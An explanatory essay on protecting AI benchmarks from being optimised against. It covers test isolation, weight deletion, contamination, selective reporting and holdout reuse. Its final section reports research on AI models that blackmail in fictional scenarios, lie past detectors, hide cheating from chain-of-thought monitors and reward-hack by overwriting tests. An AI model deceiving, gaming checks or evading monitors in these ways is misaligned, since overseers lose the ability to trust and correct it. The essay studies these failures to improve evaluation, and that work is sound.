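# Isolating AI models during a test, and deleting or quarantining them afterwards, to keep the test from being optimised against

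## What does it mean to isolate a model for a test and dispose of it afterwards?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure or compare AI models. It works only if nobody has built a model, or picked one out of several, to do well on those particular tasks. Most evaluators therefore try to protect a benchmark by keeping the questions secret or writing new ones when the old ones leak. A less common set of safeguards acts on the tested model as well. The evaluator runs the model on a machine cut off from the outside, somebody deletes the tested copy or locks it away afterwards, and the model passes the test only if it succeeds in most of several trials.

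In August 2026 Google announced a test that put a good part of this into practice. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was tested on questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which test whether a model will help with weapons, cyberattacks or violent crime, among other hazards. The test ran in Google's cloud inside a secure enclave, which is hardware that encrypts what it is computing so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Google streamed the model into the enclave, and AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and graded them. According to Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, the evaluator could not see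 the model and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined, the non-profit whose software coordinated the exchange, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the model's responses either. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code, but the test used a commercial model and secret questions, whereas an earlier trial in 2024 had used only public material.

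When the test ended, a copy of Google's model remained on a machine that two parties had shared. The pilot was designed so that shutting down the enclave would make this copy unreadable. The chip creates a fresh key for encrypting its memory each time the enclave starts, and destroys that key when the enclave stops. Anything on disk is also encrypted, under keys that exist only in the protected memory. AVERI and Google could have agreed on a different arrangement, such as keeping the copy in secure storage in case anyone later disputed the result. Google still had the original, and nobody proposed changing or deleting it.

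Whether isolation and disposal matter for the test depends on what a model retains from being tested, which is less than one might expect.

### What a test leaves behind

A model consists of code and *weights*, the numbers that it acquired in training. Write *w* for the weights, *x* for a question and *y* for the answer. Running the model means computing

y = f(w, x)

where *f* is the calculation that the code carries out. Training is a different procedure. The developer (the party that trains the model and normally holds its original weights) measures how far the answers are from the wanted ones, calls that error *L*, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

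w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the slope of the error with respect to the weights, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Repeating this step over a vast number of examples produces a working model. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals. Each copy is called a *checkpoint*, and training can continue from it later.

Only training changes the weights, *w*. An evaluator can ask a model ten thousand secret questions and the weight file will be identical afterwards. (Chat products that appear to remember their users mostly do it by storing text and including it with later questions, which doesn't change the weights.) Information from a test can therefore reach the model later in only two ways. One is through the *run state*, which is everything a run leaves behind besides the weights, including logs, transcripts, caches and any stored memory. The other is through later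 training, if somebody trains on the questions or transcripts.

Deleting a model's weights after a test removes no trace of the questions if the weights did not change during the test. An evaluator who deletes the weights but leaves the logs on the developer's server leaves the questions there too. Deleting the weights may still be worth doing for a different reason, which is that it removes a copy somebody could steal or train further with the test in mind. The exception is a system that keeps training while it works, because its weights change during the test and may hold traces of the questions.

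Optimising against a benchmark means using its items, scores or transcripts to train, alter or choose models so that they score higher on it. A developer can do this by choosing alone, even if the models remember nothing of the test. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading laboratory tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and then published the top scorer. The laboratory could have made the same selection if each variant had run on a sealed machine, provided that it saw the scores.

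### The safeguards in outline

*Isolation* means running a test so that its items cannot leak out and the model cannot get outside help. A set-up can prevent one well and the other badly.

Keeping test items inside the isolated environment protects the *held-out set*, the items that the evaluator withholds from the developer and from all training data. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) contains a lemma that the developer of a complex good, such as a trained model, can potentially fit it to any finite test that isn't kept secret. The paper considers three ways to prevent this. An evaluator can generate a fresh random test for every model, use each test only on a single announced day, as examination boards do, or run the test so that the developer never learns it. The first two are expensive because someone has to write and label a new test each time. For a system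 that detects pedestrians, that means making and annotating a new set of street scenes. Isolation is one way to keep the test secret and avoid the expense of replacing it.

Keeping outside help out of a test has become more pressing now that models can search the web. The US standards institute NIST reports that the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that performance fell by about 15% when it blocked the site that hosted many of those benchmarks. The drop is a measure of *contamination*, which occurs when information about the answers raises a score independently of the ability being measured. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* points out that people now use these systems with internet access, so a test without it no longer measures what a current system can do. Isolated testing is nonetheless ordinary practice in some places. In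 July 2026 NIST opened a programme, AITE, that tests volunteered models on unseen data in a sequestered environment, beginning with image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

*Disposal* can mean either deletion or quarantine. *Deletion* makes a copy of the weights unrecoverable. *Quarantine* keeps a copy in secure storage, to be trained or used only under stated conditions. Both apply only to a particular copy, so deleting the one in the enclave places no restriction on the one in the developer's data centre.

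The remaining safeguard is to require a *pass in most trials*, where a trial is one complete run of the test on the same model. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may succeed at a task in one trial and fail the identical task in the next. An evaluator can therefore set a *pass threshold*, such as three trials out of five, instead of relying on one run. The aim is to reduce *false passes*, which are passes by a model that lacks the property the test is meant to detect. Repetition reduces the effect of luck, but isolation is still needed because a model that already has the answers will pass every time.

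### Two tests that invite strictness

Isolating a model and disposing of it afterwards may be excessive for an ordinary benchmark with thousands of items, where leaking a few arithmetic problems raises the score slightly. But some tests check whether a system can arrive at an idea it has never encountered, and in those even a small leak gives away the whole answer.

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed one of them, the AI Consciousness Test (ACT), in the 2017 Scientific American article *Is Anyone Home?*. They observe that nearly every adult quickly grasps ideas such as life after death or two minds swapping bodies, and they attribute this to our knowing first-hand what experience is like. A system with no experience should find such ideas very hard. The examiner therefore asks the machine increasingly demanding questions, starting with whether it conceives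 of itself as anything other than its physical self. The examiner then moves on to body-swapping stories and to philosophical problems about consciousness. At the highest level, the examiner waits to see whether the machine comes up with ideas of this kind unprompted.

Schneider and Turner knew that any system that has read human writing about consciousness can talk about it convincingly. They therefore proposed boxing the system in, with no internet access and no knowledge of the world, "especially information about conscious experience and neuroscience". They thought it had to stay boxed in only during the test. They also claimed that passing is sufficient evidence of consciousness but not necessary, since an infant or an animal would fail.

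In his commentary *Is Anyone Home?*, Bishop (2018) objects that boxing a system requires somebody to first list exactly which knowledge to exclude. He passes on a reviewer's remark that cutting the connection achieves nothing if the box comes pre-loaded with the contents of the web. This applies to today's language models, whose weights already contain what they know about how humans talk about consciousness before the test begins. Testers would have to restrict the training data, which is much harder than disconnecting a model from the internet. The restriction may also be self-defeating. *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) raises the possibility that a system denied large parts of philosophy, science and literature could never acquire a vocabulary rich enough to pass.

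Bishop also objects that someone could program a machine to pass. Schneider had said at a conference in 2017 that the test could be reused with the same questions. Suppose a machine passes by giving certain answers to a fixed list of *k* questions. A trivial program that stores those *k* answers and prints each one when asked the matching question behaves identically, so it must pass too, but hardly anyone would call it conscious.

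I think this objection has a practical part and a philosophical part. In practice, whoever writes the trivial program needs the questions in advance, and keeping the questions secret and using them only once, on an isolated machine, prevents that. The philosophical part remains, because a large enough table of answers to every possible question would pass any behavioural test, even with isolation and deletion. So the claim that a pass is *sufficient* seems too strong to me. A weaker claim is easier to defend. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a review of ways to assess AI consciousness, reports the view that even a weak test can legitimately shift one's confidence without settling the question, though a test validated on humans becomes less reliable the less the tested system resembles them.

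*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) notes that a laboratory might also cheat by making its models fail tests for consciousness, to escape rules protecting conscious AI.

The other test concerns scientific discovery. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, ask whether a system that has only what people knew before a great discovery can make the discovery itself. For special relativity the cut-off would be 1905. The procedure runs as follows:

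1. The developers define their system and its training procedure, and a committee reviews the procedure for bias.
2. The committee reveals which discovery it has chosen.
3. It supplies a dataset from which it has excluded everything later than the cut-off.
4. The system trains on that data, again under review, so that no "guiding hand" nudges it towards the solution.
5. The system receives the questions that were open at the time, worded so that they do not even suggest that an answer exists.
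6. A team separate from the developers supplies the results of any experiment the system requests, if the period's technology allowed it.

The run ends when the system concludes that it has succeeded, asserts a wrong answer or gives up. Success means producing ideas that are formally equivalent to the historical ones or that encompass them.

The proposal requires heavy monitoring, and nearly all of it concerns what goes into the system. In its current form, examiners must also make sure that the system has no access during training to knowledge from outside the committee's dataset. Benrimoh and colleagues call one rediscovery remarkable and "5 or 10" extraordinary, but they do not say how many are needed to pass, which is one of the points still to be settled before anyone can run the test. Even ten rediscoveries would not be repeated trials of one test, because each would be a different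 test.

In the fourth step, the data stay available during the challenge so that the system can re-train itself as needed. This is the exception mentioned earlier, where the weights change during the test. A checkpoint saved at the end of a failed attempt could have been trained on the committee's questions and experimental results, which would give it an advantage in a second attempt. The committee could not easily switch to a different discovery, because few great discoveries have a clean before and after. If any test justifies deleting or locking away the tested weights, this one does, but neither Benrimoh and colleagues nor Schneider and Turner ask for it.

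### Has anyone joined the parts?

The nearest thing to a combination of ignorance and repetition is a thought experiment. Rivelli (2025), in *Probing for Qualia in AI systems*, imagines language models whose training data contain nothing about the philosophy of consciousness, and lets them talk to one another at length. His example is 1,000 independent conversations of a million words each. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the systems have experiences which affect what they do, and *E* the event that they start discussing the puzzle of consciousness unprompted. The weight of the evidence is then the ratio

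BF = P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)

by which one multiplies the prior odds on *H*. If one began at 1% and thought such talk twenty times likelier from a system with experiences, a single occurrence would raise the figure to about 17% (the numbers are an illustration, not Rivelli's). He adds control runs on systems with training data so minimal that they certainly hold nothing on the subject, to find out how often such talk arises anyway.

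Every occurrence counts for something and none is decisive, so this is not a majority rule. If the data cleaning missed something, all 1,000 conversations inherit the same flaw, and running more will not average it out. Rivelli doubts that anyone could currently clean the data well enough, so he recommends treating the whole proposal as a thought experiment. The proposal includes no step for disposing of the weights.

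The Google pilot, by contrast, provides isolation and destroys the enclave's copy but has no rule about repeated passes. An escrow body could take in both the model and the questions, run the test and delete both, but it would still need such a rule. No published protocol seems to include all three safeguards. Anyone who wants all three has to combine practices that developed separately and for different reasons, not all of which match the new purpose. Shutting down the enclave, for instance, protects Google's trade secrets at least as much as it protects AVERI's questions.

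## How can a test that has been taken once shape later models?

Testing does not change an ordinary model's weights, so a test can affect later models only through records or people. The developer may train on the questions, release whichever version scored best, or respond to the finding that a model failed. The evidence is much stronger for some of these routes than for others, and no single safeguard blocks them all.

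### From the developer's logs into training data

When an evaluator tests a model over the developer's service, the developer's servers receive every question as readable text. If the developer stores this text and later trains on stored conversations, it will train on the test, even if nobody intended to cheat. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of benchmarking papers which found that 42% may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way, about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. The researchers who ran these tests had used the models under terms that did not rule out training on users' conversations. These figures cover the data OpenAI could have used, which may be far more than it trained on.

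Trask and colleagues argue that contracts and no-logging systems could still fail to stop an accidental leak into a later training run. They give no example of this happening, and an outsider would struggle to find one. The usual approach is to look for traces in the finished model. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses perplexity, which is low when a text is easy for the model to predict, and n-gram accuracy, which measures how often the model reproduces short stretches of a test item word for word. Trask and colleagues summarise the result as strong evidence of leakage for roughly half of 31 models. Such traces show that a model was trained on the items, but not whether those items came from a leaked log or from a copy of the benchmark on a public website.

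How much leaked test items raise a model's score depends on how many times they appear in its training data. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which dozens of small language models, with 34 million to 344 million weights, were deliberately trained on ordinary text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored close to those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

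These models were small and trained on 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight. The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made up roughly a fifth of the smallest model's training data and 2% of the largest model's. The log of one test run adds a single copy to a far larger corpus, and it normally contains the questions without the official solutions. On this evidence, one leaked run should barely change a model's score on an ordinary benchmark.

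However, Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how much probability each model gave to the official solutions, and here a single copy of the test did have an effect. It took almost all the models past the best result that clean training could reach with unlimited computing power. That limit is extrapolated from a fitted curve, so it is less certain than the scores themselves.

It is unclear whether a contaminated model learns anything beyond the leaked items. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models' scores fell back to almost zero, which suggests pure memorisation. But the clean models also scored almost zero, so there was hardly any mathematical ability for the leaked problems to build on. A larger model might apply more of what it learned to new problems. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites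 an earlier experiment in which training on reworded test items brought a model with 13 billion weights up to GPT-4's level.

Further training on fresh text, which dilutes the leaked items, weakened the effect in the small models. So did a higher sampling temperature, which makes a model pick its words more randomly. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. A memorised solution has to be reproduced word for word, so a few random choices are enough to break it.

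A developer can also gain from training on prompts that merely resemble the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, where the public compares answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A developer that serves its model to the Arena from its own machines receives every prompt that users send to that model. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them briefly further) on a fixed budget and varied the share of training data that came from the Arena. Raising that share from 0 to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks hardly benefited. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but this was a controlled experiment that anyone with similar data could repeat.

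### Published questions and transcripts

Evaluators often publish questions and transcripts so that others can check the result. Once on the open web, this material can end up in the next model's training data, and a transcript with a correct answer helps a model more than the question alone.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks taken from public code repositories. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and hidden tests check the model's fix. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created the Verified set, stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

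OpenAI had noticed that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that this setting was added in a later release of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models from three developers (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) for up to 15 turns per task to see what they had memorised. Each of them reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID number.

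GPT-5 had access to the correct repairs while it questioned the models, so it could have revealed them. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this, then reviewed them by hand. The company published examples but no rate, so readers can't tell how many of the 500 tasks each model had seen or how many points this added to its score.

OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. These flaws compound the problem of contamination, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass an unfair test that an equally able model without that memory would fail.

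These models learned from public code and discussion, not from records of earlier test runs, so the audit is only indirect evidence about transcripts. It does show that material on the open web reaches the models of several competing developers. OpenAI recommends putting benchmarks behind passwords and marking the files with canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that let developers find the files and filter them out. Developers have to choose to filter, and filtering misses copies that no longer contain the string.

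OpenAI advised others to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later reported that frontier models' scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that it had since audited that benchmark too. Some of the rise must be real progress, but the scores alone aren't enough to determine how much.

### What the tested system keeps

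A system with a memory store can save a question during one test and retrieve it in the next, and so can a successor that inherits the store. Files that a programming agent leaves on the machine where it worked can pass on information in the same way. Angulo and colleagues describe test environments that contained leftover files, solutions in configuration files, and project histories that included the finished repair. The model could reach the answer during the run, so these cases are also a problem for isolation. An evaluator can deal with leftovers by starting every trial from a clean copy of the environment and destroying that copy afterwards.

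Developers can also start from the tested checkpoint and patch it. Suppose a model fails a safety test by answering 40 of 500 dangerous requests. The developer writes good refusals for those 40, or for requests like them, briefly continues training from the same checkpoint and submits the result. Starting from the tested checkpoint only saves training time, because nearly all the training is already done. The transcript, or failing that a breakdown of the score by type of hazard, makes the patch specific to the test.

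A patch may really improve a model. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on MATH's separate training problems, those that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set got better at predicting the test solutions. The heavily contaminated ones got worse, apparently because they were forgetting what they had memorised. Yet most of the contaminated models improved on new problems with altered numbers. The original test can therefore understate a model's progress, and after a patch aimed at particular questions it could overstate it. An evaluator needs new questions to tell a repaired model from one that has only learned to pass the test, which is one argument for discarding failed models instead of patching them.

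Deleting the tested checkpoint makes a patch harder but rarely impossible, because the developer usually still has a slightly earlier checkpoint, the training data and the code.

### Choosing among versions by score

Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for images. The Arena let a few developers test variants in private and withhold the scores they didn't like. Singh and colleagues found Meta's variants by tracking which anonymous models on the site belonged to which company between January and March 2025, in a study of two million comparisons covering 243 models. They could not see the variants' scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained.

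They therefore ran a small trial, submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them in the ranking. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would have moved up four places without improving the model. Two versions that did differ scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

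One can work out the size of the effect for an ordinary benchmark. Suppose a developer has 27 equally good variants, each of which would answer 60% of all possible questions of this kind correctly, and the test has 500 items. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 percentage points. Some variants will land above 60% and some below. The best of 27 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.0 standard errors above the middle, so the winner should score around

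60% + 2.0 × 2.2% ≈ 64%

No question has leaked, and no variant is better than the others. On a fresh set of 500 questions, the top-scoring variant would probably drop back to about 60%.

The same thing happens with a pass threshold. If passing requires 64%, each of these models has roughly a 4% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 27 passes is above 60%.

The calculation somewhat overstates the effect because it treats the 27 errors as independent, whereas variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the top score would be about 63%. Real variants also differ in quality, so the top scorer will often be a better model as well as a luckier one, but its score will still be too high on average.

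Isolation and deletion would not change these numbers, but limiting the number of attempts or publishing all of them would help. Singh and colleagues recommend doing both, with a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on how many variants each developer can test at a time, for example three.

### What the developer's staff learn

People also remember results. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) describes this in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit a model, see its score on hidden data and submit again. Teams refine their approach if the score improves and try something else if it gets worse. Once a team changes its model because of an earlier score, the model is no longer independent of the hidden items, and its next score may be too high even if nobody has seen them.

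How much a test can shape later models depends on how much the evaluator reports. A pass-or-fail verdict carries one bit of information. A score on 500 items has 501 possible values, so it can carry about 9 bits. Separate scores for ten hazard categories with 50 items each can carry up to 57 bits, and they also show the developer's staff where to direct the next round of training. Full transcripts reveal the whole test. But a developer that learns only that its model failed can't do much to make it safer.

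### Limiting what repeated scores reveal

Someone who sees enough scores can reconstruct some of the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with a simulated competition that has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that were at least half right, and answers each question by majority vote among them. The kept lists agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and voting combines these small advantages. The final list scores above 50% on the leaderboard but is useless on any other questions. With *k* submissions and *n* hidden items, the inflation grows like √(k/n).

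Their remedy, the Ladder, is to show a new score only when it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. Let *E* be the new submission's error rate on the hidden items, *R* the best error rate reported so far, and *m* the margin:

- If E < R − m, report E, rounded to the nearest multiple of *m*, as the new best.
- Otherwise report R again.

If the margin is two points and a developer's best score is 60%, a new model that gets 61.5% is still reported as 60%, while one that gets 64% is reported as 64%. This hides small fluctuations, so the attacker no longer learns which random lists were slightly lucky. An error rate can fall by a full margin only so many times before it reaches zero, which limits the total feedback however often someone submits. Blum and Hardt prove that, with k submissions and n test examples, the error of the reported best score is at most on the order of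 (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The number of submissions affects this bound only through its logarithm, so a thousand attempts do little more harm than a hundred.

However, the Ladder would not help much with the 27 variants, because it reports the best score to within about one margin, and luck has raised that score. Blum and Hardt also prove that no reporting method can reduce the worst-case error below the order of √(log k / n), even if the developer fixes all *k* models in advance. The Ladder prevents the much larger inflation that comes from learning between submissions. It is weaker against a developer with several accounts, since the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). A cap on attempts should therefore apply to each developer, not each model name.

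In practice, the damage from repeated submissions can be small. Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle competition with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions, and found little overfitting even under Kaggle's ordinary rules. They suggest that people who only check whether a new model is clearly better than their last one are already following the Ladder without knowing it.

The reusable holdout addresses the same problem for researchers who want to check many ideas against one hidden set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in the paper behind Hardt's article, split the data into an open training set and a hidden holdout set. An algorithm called Thresholdout compares a result on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training value, which the researcher already had. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout value with random noise added. The researcher therefore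 learns about the hidden set only when the two results differ this much, and then only approximately.

A test of Thresholdout used an open set and a hidden set of 10,000 data points each. Every point had 10,000 random attributes and a label assigned by coin toss, so no method could truly do better than 50%. Using the hidden set first to pick 500 promising attributes and then to grade the result gave a reported accuracy of over 63%. Thresholdout removed this false gain. Applying it to a language-model benchmark would require an open set of questions of the same kind as the hidden ones, which many evaluators don't offer.

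A simpler rule applies when a test returns only a pass or fail verdict. The same researchers point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that *b* bits of feedback can steer a developer towards at most 2^b different next models, so the chance of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most 2^b. With 500 items drawn at random, the chance that a model chosen without any feedback scores 10 percentage points above its true level is at most e^(−10), or about 0.005%. After ten verdicts, each giving one bit, the limit is 1,024 times higher, which is still under 5%. If the developer stops at the first pass, every earlier verdict was a fail, so there is only one possible history before each attempt. The limit for 27 attempts is then 27 times the original one, or roughly 0.1%.

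That guarantee holds only if the developer learns nothing about the test except the verdicts. A single leaked log would break it, so the guarantee requires isolation as well as limits on scores.

### Which safeguards close which routes

Blocking every route from past tests to later models would still leave some contamination. Angulo and colleagues divide contamination into five types according to which countermeasure fails, and argue that keeping a test set private prevents only one of them, direct exposure to the items. A model may also have read the documents the questions were based on, or already know the outcome of an event it is supposed to predict. It may have practised so many similar puzzles that it recognises the pattern, or it may find the answer during the run. Most of this can happen before any model has taken the test, so no rule about tested models will prevent it.

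Deleting the evaluator's copy of the model does very little to close the routes that begin with a test if the developer keeps the original, because the developer doesn't need that copy to make a patch and can still use the scores and logs. Deleting the run state does considerably more to close them. In the table, "isolation" means the developer learns the score but cannot read the questions or answers.

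| Route to later models | Isolation | Deleting the evaluator's copy | Deleting run state | Deleting the developer's checkpoint | Limiting attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs enter training data | Closes it | No effect | Closes it, if nobody has copied the logs | No effect | Fewer leaked copies |
| Published transcripts enter training data | Only until someone publishes them | No effect | Only for transcripts not yet published | No effect | Fewer transcripts |
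| The system keeps a memory or cache | Partly: a store may survive inside the test environment | No effect, unless the weights changed during the test | Closes it | No effect on a separate store | A single attempt leaves no later run to benefit |
| The developer patches the tested checkpoint | Partly: the developer lacks the transcripts | No effect while the developer keeps the original | Partly: removes the transcripts | Raises the cost; earlier checkpoints remain | Partly: restricts retakes |
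| The developer chooses versions by score | No effect | No effect | No effect once the score is out | No effect on the choice among the rest | The main remedy |
| Staff learn from a failure | Partly: they learn the score only | No effect | No effect on what they remember | No effect | Partly: fewer results to learn from |

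## Why discard a model that fails instead of training it to pass?

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott (March 2025) argued that a test stays informative if developers use it to reject models, but not if they train models to pass it. This is a reason to discard a model that fails, even though training a large model again costs far more than patching the failed one. His example is a test for misalignment. A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developers intended, and it may behave well enough to hide this. The same reasoning applies to any fault that a test can miss.

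### The argument and its arithmetic

MacDermott starts from three premises:

1. The developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, and most of them are bad. An idea picked at random produces an aligned model 10% of the time.
2. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.
3. The test is easy to get round. A misaligned model that fails needs only a small change to its weights to become a misaligned model that passes. An aligned model that fails is equally easy to alter.

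Suppose the developer trains 100 models from randomly chosen ideas. Ten are aligned and 90 are misaligned, and nine from each group pass the test. Of the 82 that fail, only one is aligned.

The developer could train against the test by adding a penalty for failure to the error that training reduces. If the third premise holds, the easiest way to avoid the penalty is the small change that lets a misaligned model pass the test while remaining misaligned. All 100 models would then pass, and 10% of them would be aligned, the same share as without the test. MacDermott presents this outcome as likely but not certain, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would alter training.

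Alternatively, the developer saves the test for the end, discards any model that fails and trains a new one from another random idea. Bayes' rule gives the share of passing models that are aligned:

P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%

This result follows mathematically from the premises. The difference between 50% and 10% comes from the 82 models that failed. Each has about a 1.2% chance of being aligned, and a patch that only teaches it to pass doesn't change that chance. Discarding these models keeps them out of the group that passes.

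MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it turns out to speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize. The first passer-by looks up the translation and collects the money, whether or not they speak French.

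The drawback of Alice's method is the number of people she has to ask. Similarly, only 18% of the models pass, so the developer needs on average 1 / 0.18 ≈ 5.6 complete training runs to get one that does, and half of the models that pass are still misaligned. MacDermott adds that a few decent, independent detectors could together be as good as one very good detector. With his numbers, a second test of the same quality would raise the aligned share of accepted models from 50% to 90%, but the developer would need about 11 training runs for each model that passes both. This assumes that misaligned models that pass the first test are no more likely than other misaligned models to pass the second.

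### Does training against a test leave the fault in place?

The third premise is a claim about how models learn, so experiments can check it. The closest real case comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In fictional scenarios that offered a motive and an opportunity, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well. The average rate of misconduct on the three tests fell from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training answers also reasoned about ethics, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

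This training did not reduce misalignment on a set of automated audits that Anthropic had also kept out of training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such scenarios, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the audits.

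Other experiments show that training against a detector can remove a fault. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) collected 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. They built a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, and used it to help decide which answers to reward. Undetected lies received the highest reward, truthful answers received less, and detected lies were penalised.

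Whether models found that strategy depended on the detector and the training method. One method let the model try out its own answers and learn which ones scored well. A model trained this way lied in 93% of its answers to a sample of test questions when the detector caught 57% of lies, and in 8% when the detector caught 95%. Another method trained the model only on the fixed pairs of answers, so the model had little opportunity to discover what the detector missed. Models trained that way lied less than 25% of the time with detectors of realistic quality. A strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model also helped.

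The models in this experiment had at most 8 billion weights and had already been trained to be honest. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn how to evade a detector, though detectors also tend to work better on larger models.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 12 billion weights to correct or withdraw its own false claims. The reward came from detectors that read the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original model, which the trained model could not alter. The whole system made 58% fewer false claims, but most of this reduction came from finding and correcting claims as the model wrote, and the trained model on its own accounted for only 10 percentage points of it. The trained model made about as many factual claims as before, so it had not just become vaguer. The grader used to measure the result had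 also supplied the labels for building the detectors, so this was not a fully independent check. Prasad and colleagues accept that with more training the model might have learned evasion instead.

Wong and Engels (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, penalised one small model for reward hacking, which means earning a reward in training without doing the task as intended, for instance by overwriting the tests that check a program. Some versions of the penalty brought reward hacking down to its level before training. With others, the model learned to evade even very accurate monitors. Some monitors gave the model more information to learn from. These suppressed reward hacking, but models evaded them more often.

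MacDermott calls training against a misalignment detector "doomed", which seems too strong given these results. But a developer who has trained against a detector can't use the same detector to find out whether the fault is gone or merely hidden. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 survey of this debate, describes an OpenAI experiment on cheating in programming tasks. A monitor read the model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and penalised signs of cheating. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning. The monitor didn't see the model's actions, so hiding the plan may have been easier than giving up the cheating.

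The survey recommends training with some detectors and keeping others for evaluation. It cites a suggestion by the researcher Neel Nanda to train against a fixed detector, then build a new one to check the result. This works only if the two detectors have different blind spots. A developer could also train against one detector and discard any model that fails the other.

### How many ideas work, and do they fail together?

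Even without any training against the test, a model that passes is probably still misaligned if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. MacDermott considers a case in which 1% of alignment ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. A pass then raises the odds of alignment from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2% chance. A model would have to pass seven independent tests of this quality before it was more likely to be aligned than not.

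Matolcsi, commenting on the post, objected to a different assumption in MacDermott's example, that each idea has an independent 10% chance of working. Matolcsi expects the ideas to succeed or fail together, because many will work if alignment is easy and almost none will if it is hard.

The effect can be large. In all three situations in the table, the first model has a 10% chance of being aligned and the test is the one in MacDermott's example. The percentages are the chance that the first model to pass is aligned.

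| When the first pass comes | Each idea has a separate 10% chance | 20% chance that half the ideas work, otherwise none do | 10% chance that all the ideas work, otherwise none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Second attempt | 50% | 37% | 10% |
| Third attempt | 50% | 25% | 1.2% |
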